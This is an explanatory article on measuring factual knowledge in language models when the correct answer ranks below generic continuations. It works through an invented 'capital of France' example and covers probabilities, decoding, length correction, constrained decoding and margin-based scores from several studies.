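# Does a language model know a fact that it ranks below generic continuations?

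## What does it mean for a fact to rank below a generic continuation?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Large language models learn to do this by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, and they pick up many facts in the process. To test whether a model has learned a particular fact, researchers often give it an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of France is", and check how high "Paris" ranks among the possible next words. Sometimes "Paris" ranks below generic continuations such as "a" and "the". These words can continue the sentence truthfully without naming the capital, so the ranking leaves open whether the model knows what the capital is.

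The question is difficult partly because it depends on what "know" means, and partly because it depends on what the probabilities measure. Where the probabilities come from helps explain what they measure.

### From a prompt to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of openly downloadable models from Meta, has about 128,000 of them, as Tao, Wang and colleagues note in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024). Given a prompt (the text so far), the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to one. For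 a token *i* with logit *u*ᵢ,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A token's probability depends on every logit in the vocabulary, because the formula's denominator sums over all of them. That denominator cancels when one token's probability is divided by another's, so the ratio depends only on those two tokens' logits. If the logits of "a" and "the" rise and the other logits stay the same, the probability of "Paris" falls, but its ratio to the probability of "Lyon" doesn't change.

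Researchers usually work with the log-probability, which is zero for a certainty and increasingly negative for less likely tokens. Surprisal is the log-probability with the sign flipped. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) explains it with the same sentence about France, saying that a model with enough knowledge of the world should give "Tokyo" a higher surprisal than "Paris". Katz compares "Paris" with another city, but the difficulty arises when it is compared with a generic continuation such as "a".

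### An invented example

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the next token after "The capital of France is". The numbers are made up, and we use them throughout the discussion.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| the | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| located | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Paris | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| Lyon | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| London | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.557, and no other token reaches 0.04, so "Paris" comes fourth. The three tokens above it all begin generic continuations, which are fluent continuations that neither state nor contradict the fact, such as "a city of contrasts" or "located on the Seine". "Lyon" and "London" are rival answers, which are wrong answers of the same type as the right one. "Paris" is one-fifth as probable as "a" and twenty times as probable as "Lyon".

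What comes out of the model depends on one more step, decoding, which picks a token from this list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here it takes "a", and it will take "a" however often anyone repeats the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin remark that greedy decoding tends to give generic and repetitive text, which is one reason why most systems use sampling instead. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "Paris" comes up in 4 draws out of 100. Over 25 draws the chance of seeing it at least once is about 64%, and over 100 draws about 98%. Two testers with the same model and the same prompt could therefore come away with opposite impressions, one having seen only "a" and the other having seen "Paris" several times. (The second tester should be careful, though. "Lyon" also has an 18% chance of turning up somewhere in those 100 draws.)

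Many systems also adjust a setting called temperature, a constant that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "a" becomes 25 times as probable as "Paris", and "Paris" becomes 400 times as probable as "Lyon". A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each ratio. No positive temperature changes the order of the tokens, so "a" still ranks above "Paris".

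### Answers longer than one token

Many answers are longer than "Paris" and take several tokens, which the model scores one at a time. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model gives a probability to "Charles", then, with "Charles" added to the text, a probability to "Darwin". Multiplying the two gives the probability of the whole answer. Adding their log-probabilities gives the logarithm of that probability and is easier to compute.

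Each further token multiplies the score by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose to short ones whatever their merits. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists three corrections. One can divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, or by the number of bytes, or one can subtract the log-probability that the same answer has after an empty or neutral prompt such as "Answer:". *LUMOS* (2026) uses the first correction and converts the result back into a probability, which yields the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

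$$\text{score} = \sqrt[n]{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are their probabilities, each conditional on the question and the answer tokens before it.

The choice of score can change the ranking. Extend the invented example and suppose that the four tokens of "a city of contrasts" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.01, each given the ones before. Their product is 0.0001, so the whole phrase is 400 times less probable than "Paris". Their geometric mean is 0.10, which is 2.5 times the probability of "Paris". The generic continuation therefore ranks above the fact by its first token, below it by the whole string, and above it again after the correction for length. Anyone who reports that a fact ranks below a generic continuation needs to state which score they mean.

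One way to reduce the problem is to keep everything except the answer fixed. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, put each candidate answer into a complete statement and check whether the true statement gets the highest log-probability. This removes vague openings from the comparison, though answers can still differ in length. A smaller problem, as Katz points out, is that a model can divide its probability among several written forms of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so the probability of any single form understates the total.

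### Four ways for a right answer to go unsaid

Real models, at least small ones, behave like the invented one. In *Backward Lens* (2024), two sizes of GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 completed prompts from CounterFact, a collection of unfinished factual sentences. The models got about 84% of the prompts wrong, usually by predicting a word like "a", "is" or "the". In *X-FACTR* (2020), a test of factual recall in many languages, function words that can't name an entity made up 27% of a multilingual model's errors in Greek.

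Whether a model ranks a vague completion above a specific one seems to depend on its size. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) compared vague completions, such as "his hometown", with specific ones in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smaller models ranked the vague completions higher, and the larger models ranked the specific ones higher. But the larger models did this even when the researchers replaced the person in the sentence with an invented one, about whom there was no fact to recall. Which kind of completion a model ranks higher is therefore poor evidence of whether it knows the fact.

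Displacement by a generic continuation is the case at issue here. It is easy to confuse with three others.

A model can rank a wrong answer above the right one. Tao and colleagues give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while still giving a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. This differs from ranking a generic continuation such as "a city of contrasts" first, because the generic continuation isn't false.

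Many test prompts also let the model reply "unsure", and Tao and colleagues found cases in which the right answer ranked just below that reply. Filtering out the "unsure" tokens raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 11.2% to 23.0% on questions about the most popular entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version rose only from 9.8% to 13.6%. Even with the filter, both models failed to answer most of the questions in this test correctly.

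Finally, the model can withhold the answer. Developers train chatbots to favour refusals over harmful replies, and can also give them standing instructions. Jurafsky and Martin quote one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that rules out providing information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that refuses for such reasons may still have every detail of the answer.

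These cases differ in what would happen if we removed the words ranked above the right answer. In the invented example, removing "a", "the" and "located" would put "Paris" first. In the Washington case, "Seattle" would still rank above "Olympia" after we removed every generic word. If we removed "unsure", the right answer would appear some of the time. If we removed the opening words of a refusal, the model would probably refuse in other words.

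For this reason, a finding about one case may not carry over to another. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) study questions on which a model picks the wrong token although the right one can be decoded from its internal states. They put three worked examples before every prompt because base models (models trained only to continue text) otherwise often began with a narrating word instead of an answer. With the examples, at least 96% of the fully correct replies in the eight main models started with the answer. The prompts therefore removed most of the generic openings before the experiment began. The findings about a wrong answer outranking the right one, as when "Seattle" beats "Olympia", may also hold when a generic word does so, as when "a" beats "Paris", but that needs separate evidence.

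### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of a test in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which turned facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had models rank about 21,000 single tokens for the gap. A model counted as knowing the fact if the right word came first. By this standard BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, knew 32.3% of the facts in the largest collection, averaged over types of fact, although the right word was among its top ten around 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues granted that another wording would sometimes have done better, and called their scores a lower bound. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found and combined better wordings, which raised the score of the smaller BERT-base from 31.1% to 39.6%. In one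 of their examples BERT answers "Intel" to "DirectX is developed by ___", but gives the correct "Microsoft" for "___ released the DirectX", with "They" and "It" close behind. If "They" had scored a little higher, BERT would have been marked as not knowing who makes DirectX. Models that write from left to right are more prone to this problem, because they see only the text before the gap, while BERT also sees what follows, and a full stop there makes "a" a bad fit. *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors* (Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem explicitly, with "The capital of France is a city of contrasts" as its example.

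There are five possible answers. The first, the standard of Petroni and colleagues, is that a model knows what it says when asked. By this standard, the model in the invented example doesn't know the capital of France. The second, proposed by Ammar Khodja and colleagues, is that a model knows an answer if it ranks it above rival answers. The model in the example passes this test against "Lyon" and "London". The third is that a model knows what an observer can read inside it. This would cover a case in *Inside-Out* (2025) where a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although a score from its internal states put that answer above every wrong candidate. The fourth is that a model knows what it can produce across contexts, which Jiang and colleagues approximate by counting a fact as known if any one of their prompts brings it out. The fifth is that "know" does not apply to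 language models at all. Ruscio and Thompson don't draw this conclusion, but they set the word aside and ask only which tokens are decodable and which one wins.

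## Does a generic continuation compete with the fact?

In the invented example, "a" is five times as probable as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The two tokens compete for probability, because only one can come next, but they don't necessarily compete as answers. Reading the ranking as a sign of ignorance assumes that they do, so that a high score for "a" counts against "Paris".

### The compatibility argument

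As a continuation of "The capital of France is", "a city of contrasts" is compatible with the capital being Paris, while "Lyon" is not. A writer who knows the capital is Paris may therefore write either "Paris" or "a city of contrasts". A base model has learned to predict what writers put next, so its probability for "a" estimates how often they write "a" there and doesn't indicate which city is the capital.

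Suppose every author in a collection of texts knows the capital of France and never gets it wrong. Of every 100 sentences in the collection that begin "The capital of France is", 20 continue with "a" and 4 with "Paris". A model that predicted this collection perfectly would give "a" a probability of 0.20 and "Paris" 0.04, as in the example. Learning more about France wouldn't raise the 0.04, because it already matches how often "Paris" comes next.

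Ammar Khodja and colleagues call such continuations "out-of-subject" and assume they carry no information about the fact being tested. They also warn against comparing an answer's probability across models. A model trained on questions and answers will give "Paris" more probability after a question than a model trained on web pages, even if it knows the fact no better.

The argument shows only that a low rank for "Paris" is consistent with knowledge. A model that had learned nothing about France could also rank "a" first. Distinguishing that model from one that knows the fact requires looking beyond the first token.

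### Adding up the paths to "Paris"

A text can name the capital without "Paris" being the next word, as in "the city of Paris" or "of course Paris". The probability that the model names Paris as the capital is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that name it. The table gives four of these paths. The figures for "Paris", "the" and "a", and for "city" after "a", come from the earlier example, and the rest are newly invented.

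| Path | Token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.04 | 0.0400 |
| the city of Paris | 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 | 0.0243 |
| of course Paris | 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.50 | 0.0080 |
| a city called Paris | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| Total | | 0.0732 |

The probability of "Paris" as the first token is 0.04, a little over half of the total probability of naming Paris, because it leaves out continuations that reach "Paris" after other words. The 0.15 for "the" covers every continuation that begins with "the", and about a sixth of it belongs to "the city of Paris". A ranking of first tokens therefore compares groups of continuations, and some of those in the group ranked above "Paris" also name Paris.

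After "the city of", the model in the example gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90. A model that didn't know the capital would have to spread its probability over many cities there, unless it completed the phrase with "Paris" just because "the city of Paris" is common. Trying the same words after "The capital of Italy is" would show whether the model does this. If "Lyon" gets 0.01 after "the city of", "Paris" is 90 times as likely as "Lyon" there, compared with 20 times at the first token.

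In practice there are too many paths to list. One can instead sample, say, 1,000 continuations and count those that name Paris as the capital. If the true total probability is 0.073, the count would usually fall between 57 and 89. A person or another model has to read the continuations, because "a city much larger than Paris" contains the word without giving the answer. Ammar Khodja and colleagues sum only the probabilities of the answer's different names, each followed by an end-of-sentence token. This includes alternative names for a city or a person, but not paths that go through generic words before reaching the answer.

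### What a vague answer suggests

If someone asks a woman what the capital of France is and she replies "a city", her reply is true, but the listener will suspect that she doesn't know, because people fit the detail of an answer to what they know. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, illustrate this with dates of birth. A parent gives a child's full date of birth, a fan may give only the year or decade of a celebrity's birth, and someone who has never heard of the person says so.

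Srinivas and colleagues connect this habit to two of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires (the maxim of quantity) and assert only what they know (the maxim of quality). A speaker who can't do both can make what the researchers call a Gricean retreat, giving up detail to keep to the truth, for instance by calling the cyclist Allan Peiper "an Australian" or just "a person".

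If models behave in this way, the compatibility argument proves too little. A vague answer can be consistent with the fact and still be evidence that the speaker lacks it. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often the ignorant give vague answers than the knowledgeable do:

$$\frac{P(\text{ignorant} \mid \text{vague})}{P(\text{knows} \mid \text{vague})} = \frac{P(\text{vague} \mid \text{ignorant})}{P(\text{vague} \mid \text{knows})} \times \frac{P(\text{ignorant})}{P(\text{knows})}$$

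Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of people who don't know a capital give a vague answer, as do 2% of people who know it. A vague answer then makes the odds that someone doesn't know the capital 20 times as high. If both groups gave vague answers equally often, the odds wouldn't change.

A further objection to crediting the model with the fact is that knowing something may have to make a difference to what one says or does. A probability of 0.04 that never reaches the output seems not to meet that requirement. With greedy decoding, the model in the example prints "a", and so would a model with nothing stored about France. We think this objection is right about some cases but not this one, because here the fact affects the output a few tokens later, after "the city of", and appears in about 7 out of 100 sampled continuations. The objection applies fully only to a fact that is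 outranked on every path and after every prompt.

Generic continuations also differ in how informative they are. Ammar Khodja and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their method, that after "Paris is the capital of", "a European country" is more informative than "a country" but less so than "France". Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if the form of the question alone is enough to produce it, as with "Earth" for any question about where someone was born. By this test, "a city" is a trivial answer to a question about a capital. "Located on the Seine" is not trivial, because it is false of most capitals, and a model that reliably produced it for France but not for Italy would show some knowledge of France's capital.

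### Free continuation and direct questions

How much a vague opening suggests ignorance depends on the prompt. In an encyclopedia or a travel guide, writers who know the capital often follow "The capital of France is" with "a" or "the". They are about as likely to do so as writers who don't know it, so ranking "Paris" below "the" hardly changes the odds that the model knows the fact. After a direct question that calls for a short answer, someone who knows the answer has little reason to begin with anything else, so a vague opening is stronger evidence of ignorance.

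A question alone may not set up such an exchange for a base model, so Ruscio and Thompson needed worked examples to stop the models from opening with narration. Their prompt contained an instruction to give a short factual answer, the three solved questions, and then the new question followed by "Answer:". It worked about as well on five further models, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as on the eight main ones. At least 94.7% of these five models' fully correct replies began with an accepted answer token. The scoring accepted an answer anywhere in the first 16 tokens, so a reply such as "The capital is Paris" would also have counted, but the models rarely put a preamble before a correct answer.

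That percentage covers correct replies only, and those were a minority. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 28% of the questions correctly, and the figure doesn't show how its wrong replies began. Still, it supports a difference in how to read the two formats. If "the" outranks "Paris" after three examples of short answers, something unusual has happened, and ignorance is one plausible explanation. If "the" outranks "Paris" in a plain unfinished sentence, there is nothing unusual to explain. (Some right answers do begin with "the", so even after a question the word isn't always a generic opening.)

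### Do models become vaguer when they don't know?

The ratio in the formula can be measured, and Srinivas and colleagues came close to doing so. They took about 4,500 facts of eight kinds, including birthplaces, company headquarters and athletes' playing positions, from T-REx, a collection that matches Wikipedia sentences with database entries. For each fact, a language model wrote ten true but generic replacements for the answer, such as "a region in his country". It also invented names to replace the real subject's, each suggesting a similar background, such as another Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist.

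The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could check a sample of the names against the training text. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name at most twice. Judged by average surprisal, small models favoured generic completions and large models favoured specific ones, even for invented subjects. The preference for specific completions grew when the prompt contained more context.

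A Gricean speaker would have switched to generalities for the invented people. The larger models didn't, although their internal states contained a signal that could have guided the switch. A probe (a small classifier trained on those states) could separate real subjects from invented ones. In models above two billion parameters, it generally scored over 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

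This weakens the idea that vagueness signals ignorance within a single model. Vagueness and ignorance may well go together across the Pythia family, since small models both know fewer facts and favour generic wording. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models favour generic completions because these consist of common words, while large models have learned the style of news and encyclopedias, which usually give specifics. Some of the generic completions were also unnatural. Hardly anyone writes that a cyclist "was born in his hometown", so a model that predicts text well should give the phrase a low probability whatever it knows about the cyclist.

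Other work has found that models also give too much detail when they answer questions. Yona and colleagues asked the December 2023 version of ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Repeated samples gave different days and months but always the correct year, 1958. On about 12,000 questions that could be answered acceptably at several levels of detail, models under standard decoding tended to give specific answers that were often wrong. When the researchers had a model state only what several sampled answers had in common, accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

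More recent models still do this. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four open models for the birth and death dates of well-known people. Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, got 38% right. Cutting its answers down to the year raised this to 75%, and the same change raised the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from 50% to 83%. In these cases the models had the year right but invented the rest of the date instead of stopping there.

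Ellinger and Groh then trained the models to stop there. For the questions about dates and places, they drew 20 answers from the model itself and took the most detailed value that at least 16 of them shared. They trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if no value had enough support. Afterwards, all four models gave coarser answers more often where the original model had been less confident, but the size of the effect varied widely. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on one set of questions, low confidence multiplied the odds of a coarser answer by about 11, while for the smallest model on another set it multiplied them by only 1.3.

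Developers can train a model so that its vagueness is evidence of its uncertainty. Vagueness is weaker evidence of ignorance, because a model can be confident and wrong, and this procedure counted 16 matching answers as support whether or not they were true. In a model without such training, the human pattern may not hold.

### Whether to name a fact, and which fact to name

Completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" involves both naming a city at all and picking the right one. If these are separate abilities, a model could be good at picking the city and still rank "a" first. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied a simplified version of this problem by training very small networks on artificial sequences of 50 tokens. Most tokens were generic and followed simple statistical rules. Two positions in each sequence held a fact, a fixed pair of tokens like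 "France" and "Paris". There were 100 facts and ten templates, which could differ in their statistical rules, the positions of the fact, or both.

The networks' fact recall and their handling of generic tokens could fail separately. When the templates differed only in position and each fact had appeared in just one or two of them, the networks failed badly at recalling facts in new templates but still followed the rules for generic tokens. When the templates differed only in their rules, the networks got generic tokens wrong in new combinations, while fact recall developed only a little more slowly. Learning one still affected learning the other. Making the generic part harder delayed fact recall, and adding facts delayed the generic part.

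The networks also learned where a fact belongs before they learned which fact belongs there. This makes it hard to use the study to explain the running example, in which the model ranks "Paris" above "Lyon" but doesn't put a city first. Also, a generic token in the place of a fact was always an error in the artificial sequences, whereas "a" is an acceptable next word after "The capital of France is". The study makes it plausible that a model can be fluent without recalling facts, but it doesn't reproduce the case in which a generic word ranks above a fact that the model knows.

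### Taking the generic words away

A more direct approach is to forbid generic continuations and see what the model produces instead. If the model in the invented example can produce only "Paris", "Lyon" or "London", the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.04 to 0.93, because those three tokens now share all the probability. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. For each question, they collected every entity that the YAGO database gives as an answer to questions of that kind, so a question about a language got a list of languages. At each step, the model could produce only tokens that continued an entry on the list.

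The study scored 19,137 questions by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model gives. A further test let two Llama 3.1 models name any of 3.6 million entities, including ones that did not suit the question.

| Model | No restriction | Any of 3.6 million entities | Only entities that suit the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
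| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The middle column is the better test of displacement because it rules out generic phrases without revealing the type of answer expected. Ruling out these phrases accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain for the smaller model but only a quarter for the larger one, where the rest comes from narrowing the list.

Even the gain in the middle column can't all be due to generic openings, because the prompts already contained examples and asked for the answer alone, which should have removed many such openings. El Hamdani and colleagues attribute the low unrestricted scores mainly to strict marking, which penalised alternative names, incomplete lists and added explanations. One of their examples does involve a generic answer. An unrestricted model answered "marble" when asked what the Washington Square Arch is made from, and this was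 marked wrong because the database has "Tuckahoe marble". With the restriction, the model gave the full name.

Many errors also remained under the restriction. When the 70-billion-parameter model could name only entities that suited the question, half of its answers were still wrong, on average across question types. Generic words can't explain these errors, because the restriction excluded them and the model still ranked a wrong entity above the correct one.

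## How do margins turn probabilities into a measure of knowledge?

Restricting what a model can produce is one way to compare "Paris" with other cities alone. A margin does the same by subtraction, and the model doesn't have to produce anything. It is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor:

$$M_C(a) = S(a) - \max_{b \in C} S(b)$$

Here *a* is the correct answer, *S* is a score such as the log-probability, and *C* is the comparison set, the continuations that count as competitors. A positive margin means the correct answer ranks first in that set.

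In the invented example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.04. If every other token counts as a competitor, the strongest is "a", and "Paris" trails it with a margin of ln(0.04/0.20), or about −1.6. If only rival answers count, the strongest is "Lyon", and "Paris" leads it with a margin of ln(0.04/0.002), or about +3.0.

Adding competitors can't raise a margin, so the full-vocabulary margin can't exceed the same-type margin at the same position. The gap between the two, here 4.6, is the logarithm of the probability of "a" divided by that of "Lyon". The probability of "Paris" cancels out, so switching from one margin to the other adds information only about how the model ranks a generic word against a wrong city.

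Margins keep some information that ranks discard. "Paris" could come fourth with a probability of 0.04 or with a probability of 0.0001, barely ahead of many other cities. Megagon Labs' *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* makes this objection to ranks and proposes a different remedy, stating the fact in the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Little change would mean that the model already knew the fact. But stating that the capital is Paris could also raise "Paris" above "a" just because models tend to repeat their prompts, so a model that already knew the fact might appear not to.

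### Margins over tokens

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, use the full-vocabulary margin. For the token *y*ₜ at position *t* of the correct answer to a prompt *x*, it is

$$m_t = z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \max_{v \neq y_t} z(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *z* is the logit. The softmax denominator cancels, so the margin of "Paris" is still −1.6.

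The *y*₍<ₜ₎ in the formula stands for the earlier tokens of the correct answer. The researchers supply these tokens whether or not the model would have produced them, which is called teacher forcing. "Darwin" can therefore have a large margin after "Charles" even if the model would never have begun with "Charles", so a high average margin over an answer doesn't guarantee that the model will give it.

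Fan and colleagues describe the margin as a preference among tokens, not calibrated confidence. They apply it to scientific tasks such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, where an answer that starts with "a" would be wrong. But "a" is an acceptable continuation of "The capital of France is", so a negative margin there is harder to interpret.

Ruscio and Thompson narrow the comparison set a little, to "content tokens" that contain at least one unaccented Latin letter or digit. This excludes punctuation, line breaks and words in other scripts, but "A" and "the" remain, so the margin in the example is still −1.6. They rely on their worked examples to prevent generic openings, and they accept a model's results only if more than 70% of its fully correct replies begin with an answer token.

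### Margins over rival answers

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compare the correct answer only with rival answers, which they take from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A rival must be of the same type as the correct answer, share no name with it, and be incorrect. The last condition matters for questions such as which country borders Germany, because Poland and Switzerland are both right.

They call their sum over an answer's names its plausibility:

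$$\text{Pl}(o \mid c) = \sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda(o)} P(\lambda + \text{end} \mid c)$$

Here *c* is the unfinished sentence, Λ(*o*) is the set of names for the answer *o*, and "end" is a token that closes the sentence. The end token stops "Guinea" from collecting probability that belongs to "Guinea-Bissau". Two measures then compare the correct answer with *n* rivals *o*\*:

$$\text{Min@}n = \min_{o^*} \mathbb{1}[\text{Pl}(o \mid c) > \text{Pl}(o^* \mid c)] \qquad \text{Avg@}n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o^*} \mathbb{1}[\text{Pl}(o \mid c) > \text{Pl}(o^* \mid c)]$$

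The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Min@*n* is therefore 1 only when the correct answer scores above every rival, that is, when its same-type margin is positive. Avg@*n* is the share of rivals that it scores above. With "Lyon" and "London" as the rivals, both measures are 1 in the example, provided the end token is about equally likely after each city. If a third city scored above "Paris", Min@3 would be 0 and Avg@3 would be two-thirds. The researchers average either measure over several wordings of the sentence.

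The result depends heavily on which rival answers are compared with the correct one. The hardest rivals come from a search for the wrong answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. In a test of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 facts, the first rival found this way beat the correct answer 60% of the time. As the number of rivals grew to 100, the share of facts on which the correct answer beat them all levelled off at 35%. Out-of-date answers, such as former presidents of the United States, are also hard to beat. Where such answers existed, including them lowered by 17 percentage points the share of facts on which the correct answer beat a single rival.

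To validate the measure, Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared it with human ratings of what GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, knew about 210 facts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Another language model judges the replies | 0.293 |
| Rivals found by searching the model | 0.282 |
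| Plain probability of the answer | 0.262 |
| Random rivals of the same type | 0.225 |
| Whether the answer is among the top *n* tokens | 0.185 |

Using searched rivals beats plain probability by less than the variation between parts of the data. These ratings also can't settle whether to ignore generic continuations, because the human testers reworded each prompt until GPT2-XL gave an answer of the right type, which removed the generic replies before anyone rated the model's knowledge.

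The better evidence for the measure comes from clumsy prompts. For example, the template "is located in the" works for the United States but not for Japan. The researchers scored 32 flawed sentences and their corrected versions, then compared the two sets of scores on the same scale. Agreement was 0.92 for the rival-based measure and 0.63 for plain probability, probably because a stray "the" lowers the probability of both "Japan" and "China", so the comparison between them changes little.

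A cheaper method draws the rivals at random. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, took the right answer *a* to a question *q* and compared it with *b*, the right answer to some other question, usually of the same kind:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_t \log P(b_t \mid q, b_{<t})$$

The bars give the number of tokens in each answer, so Δ is a difference between average log-probabilities. The test used questions about places in 14 small cities and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, before it was trained on any of the answers. The model gave the right answer a higher average log-probability in 71% of pairs, although it produced that answer in only 8% of cases.

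*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds a similar gap. Small models almost never produced the right author or company founder, yet they ranked the right name above a random one at least half the time in every category. The paper concludes that the models favour the correct entity, but guessing between two names would also be right half the time, so only results well above 50% support that conclusion.

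Hand-picked rivals can also make the comparison too easy. Katz suggests comparing "Paris" with "London" and "Berlin". In the invented example, "Paris" leads "London" by 3.7 and "Lyon" by 3.0. A model could rank "London" low merely because London isn't in France.

### Counting pairs of answers

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Let *A* contain every way of naming the correct answer and *B* every way of naming some other entity of the same type. For a question *q*,

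$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,b)]$$

*K* is the average of this over all the ways of asking the question. *K*\* is 1 if *K* is 1, and 0 otherwise. The score *S* can be the probability of the answer, the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked, or the output of a probe. *K* therefore measures the degree of knowledge relative to a scoring method, so researchers can compare the results of different methods on the same model.

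In the example, "Paris" and "the city of Paris" (probability 0.0243) are both more probable than "Lyon" and "London", so *K* is 1. *K* compares each correct name with the wrong answers separately, whereas plausibility adds the names' probabilities together. If "the City of Light" had a probability of 0.0005, it would rank below both wrong answers. Only 4 of the 6 pairs would then be ranked correctly, so *K* would fall to 4/6 and *K*\* to 0, although the model would be no worse at telling Paris from Lyon.

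Generic continuations belong to neither set, so they can't lower *K*. By this definition, the model in the example knows the capital of France. An appendix to the paper adds a check that can reverse this. It calls every answer in *A* or *B* plausible and every other string of tokens implausible, with "Hello" and "#%" as examples. It then multiplies *K*<sub>q</sub> by

$$\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every plausible answer scores above every implausible one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

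In the example, "a city" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02, which is below "Paris" but above "Lyon". The check covers wrong answers as well as right ones, so "Lyon" has to outrank every implausible string. If "a city" is implausible, γ is therefore 0 and *K* falls from 1 to 0. If "a city" is plausible, it doesn't trigger the check. *K* then stays at 1 whether "a city" counts as right, because it is more probable than "Lyon" and "London", or wrong, because it is less probable than "Paris".

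Taken literally, the definition counts "a city" as implausible because the phrase doesn't name a particular city. But the examples suggest that the check was meant to catch nonsense, and "a city" is a true answer.

The paper expects reasonable scoring methods to pass the check and suggests building a special test set to confirm this. This expectation seems more realistic for scores that rate correctness than for raw probability. Adding a token can never raise a string's probability, so "San", which isn't a city, never scores below "San Francisco". Unless the score includes an end token, a model would fail the check however much geography it knew. Even with an end token, the least famous city would have to outrank "I don't know". A weaker check would require only that the correct answer outrank the implausible strings.

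The experiments in *Inside-Out* largely avoided the problem by asking for only the name of an entity. However, the prompt for two of the three models allowed the reply "None", and for questions about spouses, the grading model was instructed to mark any reply that didn't name a person as incorrect. A sampled "None" would therefore have counted as a wrong answer instead of being left out, which differs slightly from the definition.

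### Length, names and tokens

The score used to compute a margin can matter as much as the comparison set. Summed log-probability gives "Paris" a margin of +6.0 over the whole phrase "a city of contrasts", but averaging over tokens gives a margin of −0.9. The sum reflects how likely the model is to write the whole string, while the average is higher for strings with predictable parts, such as "of" after "a city".

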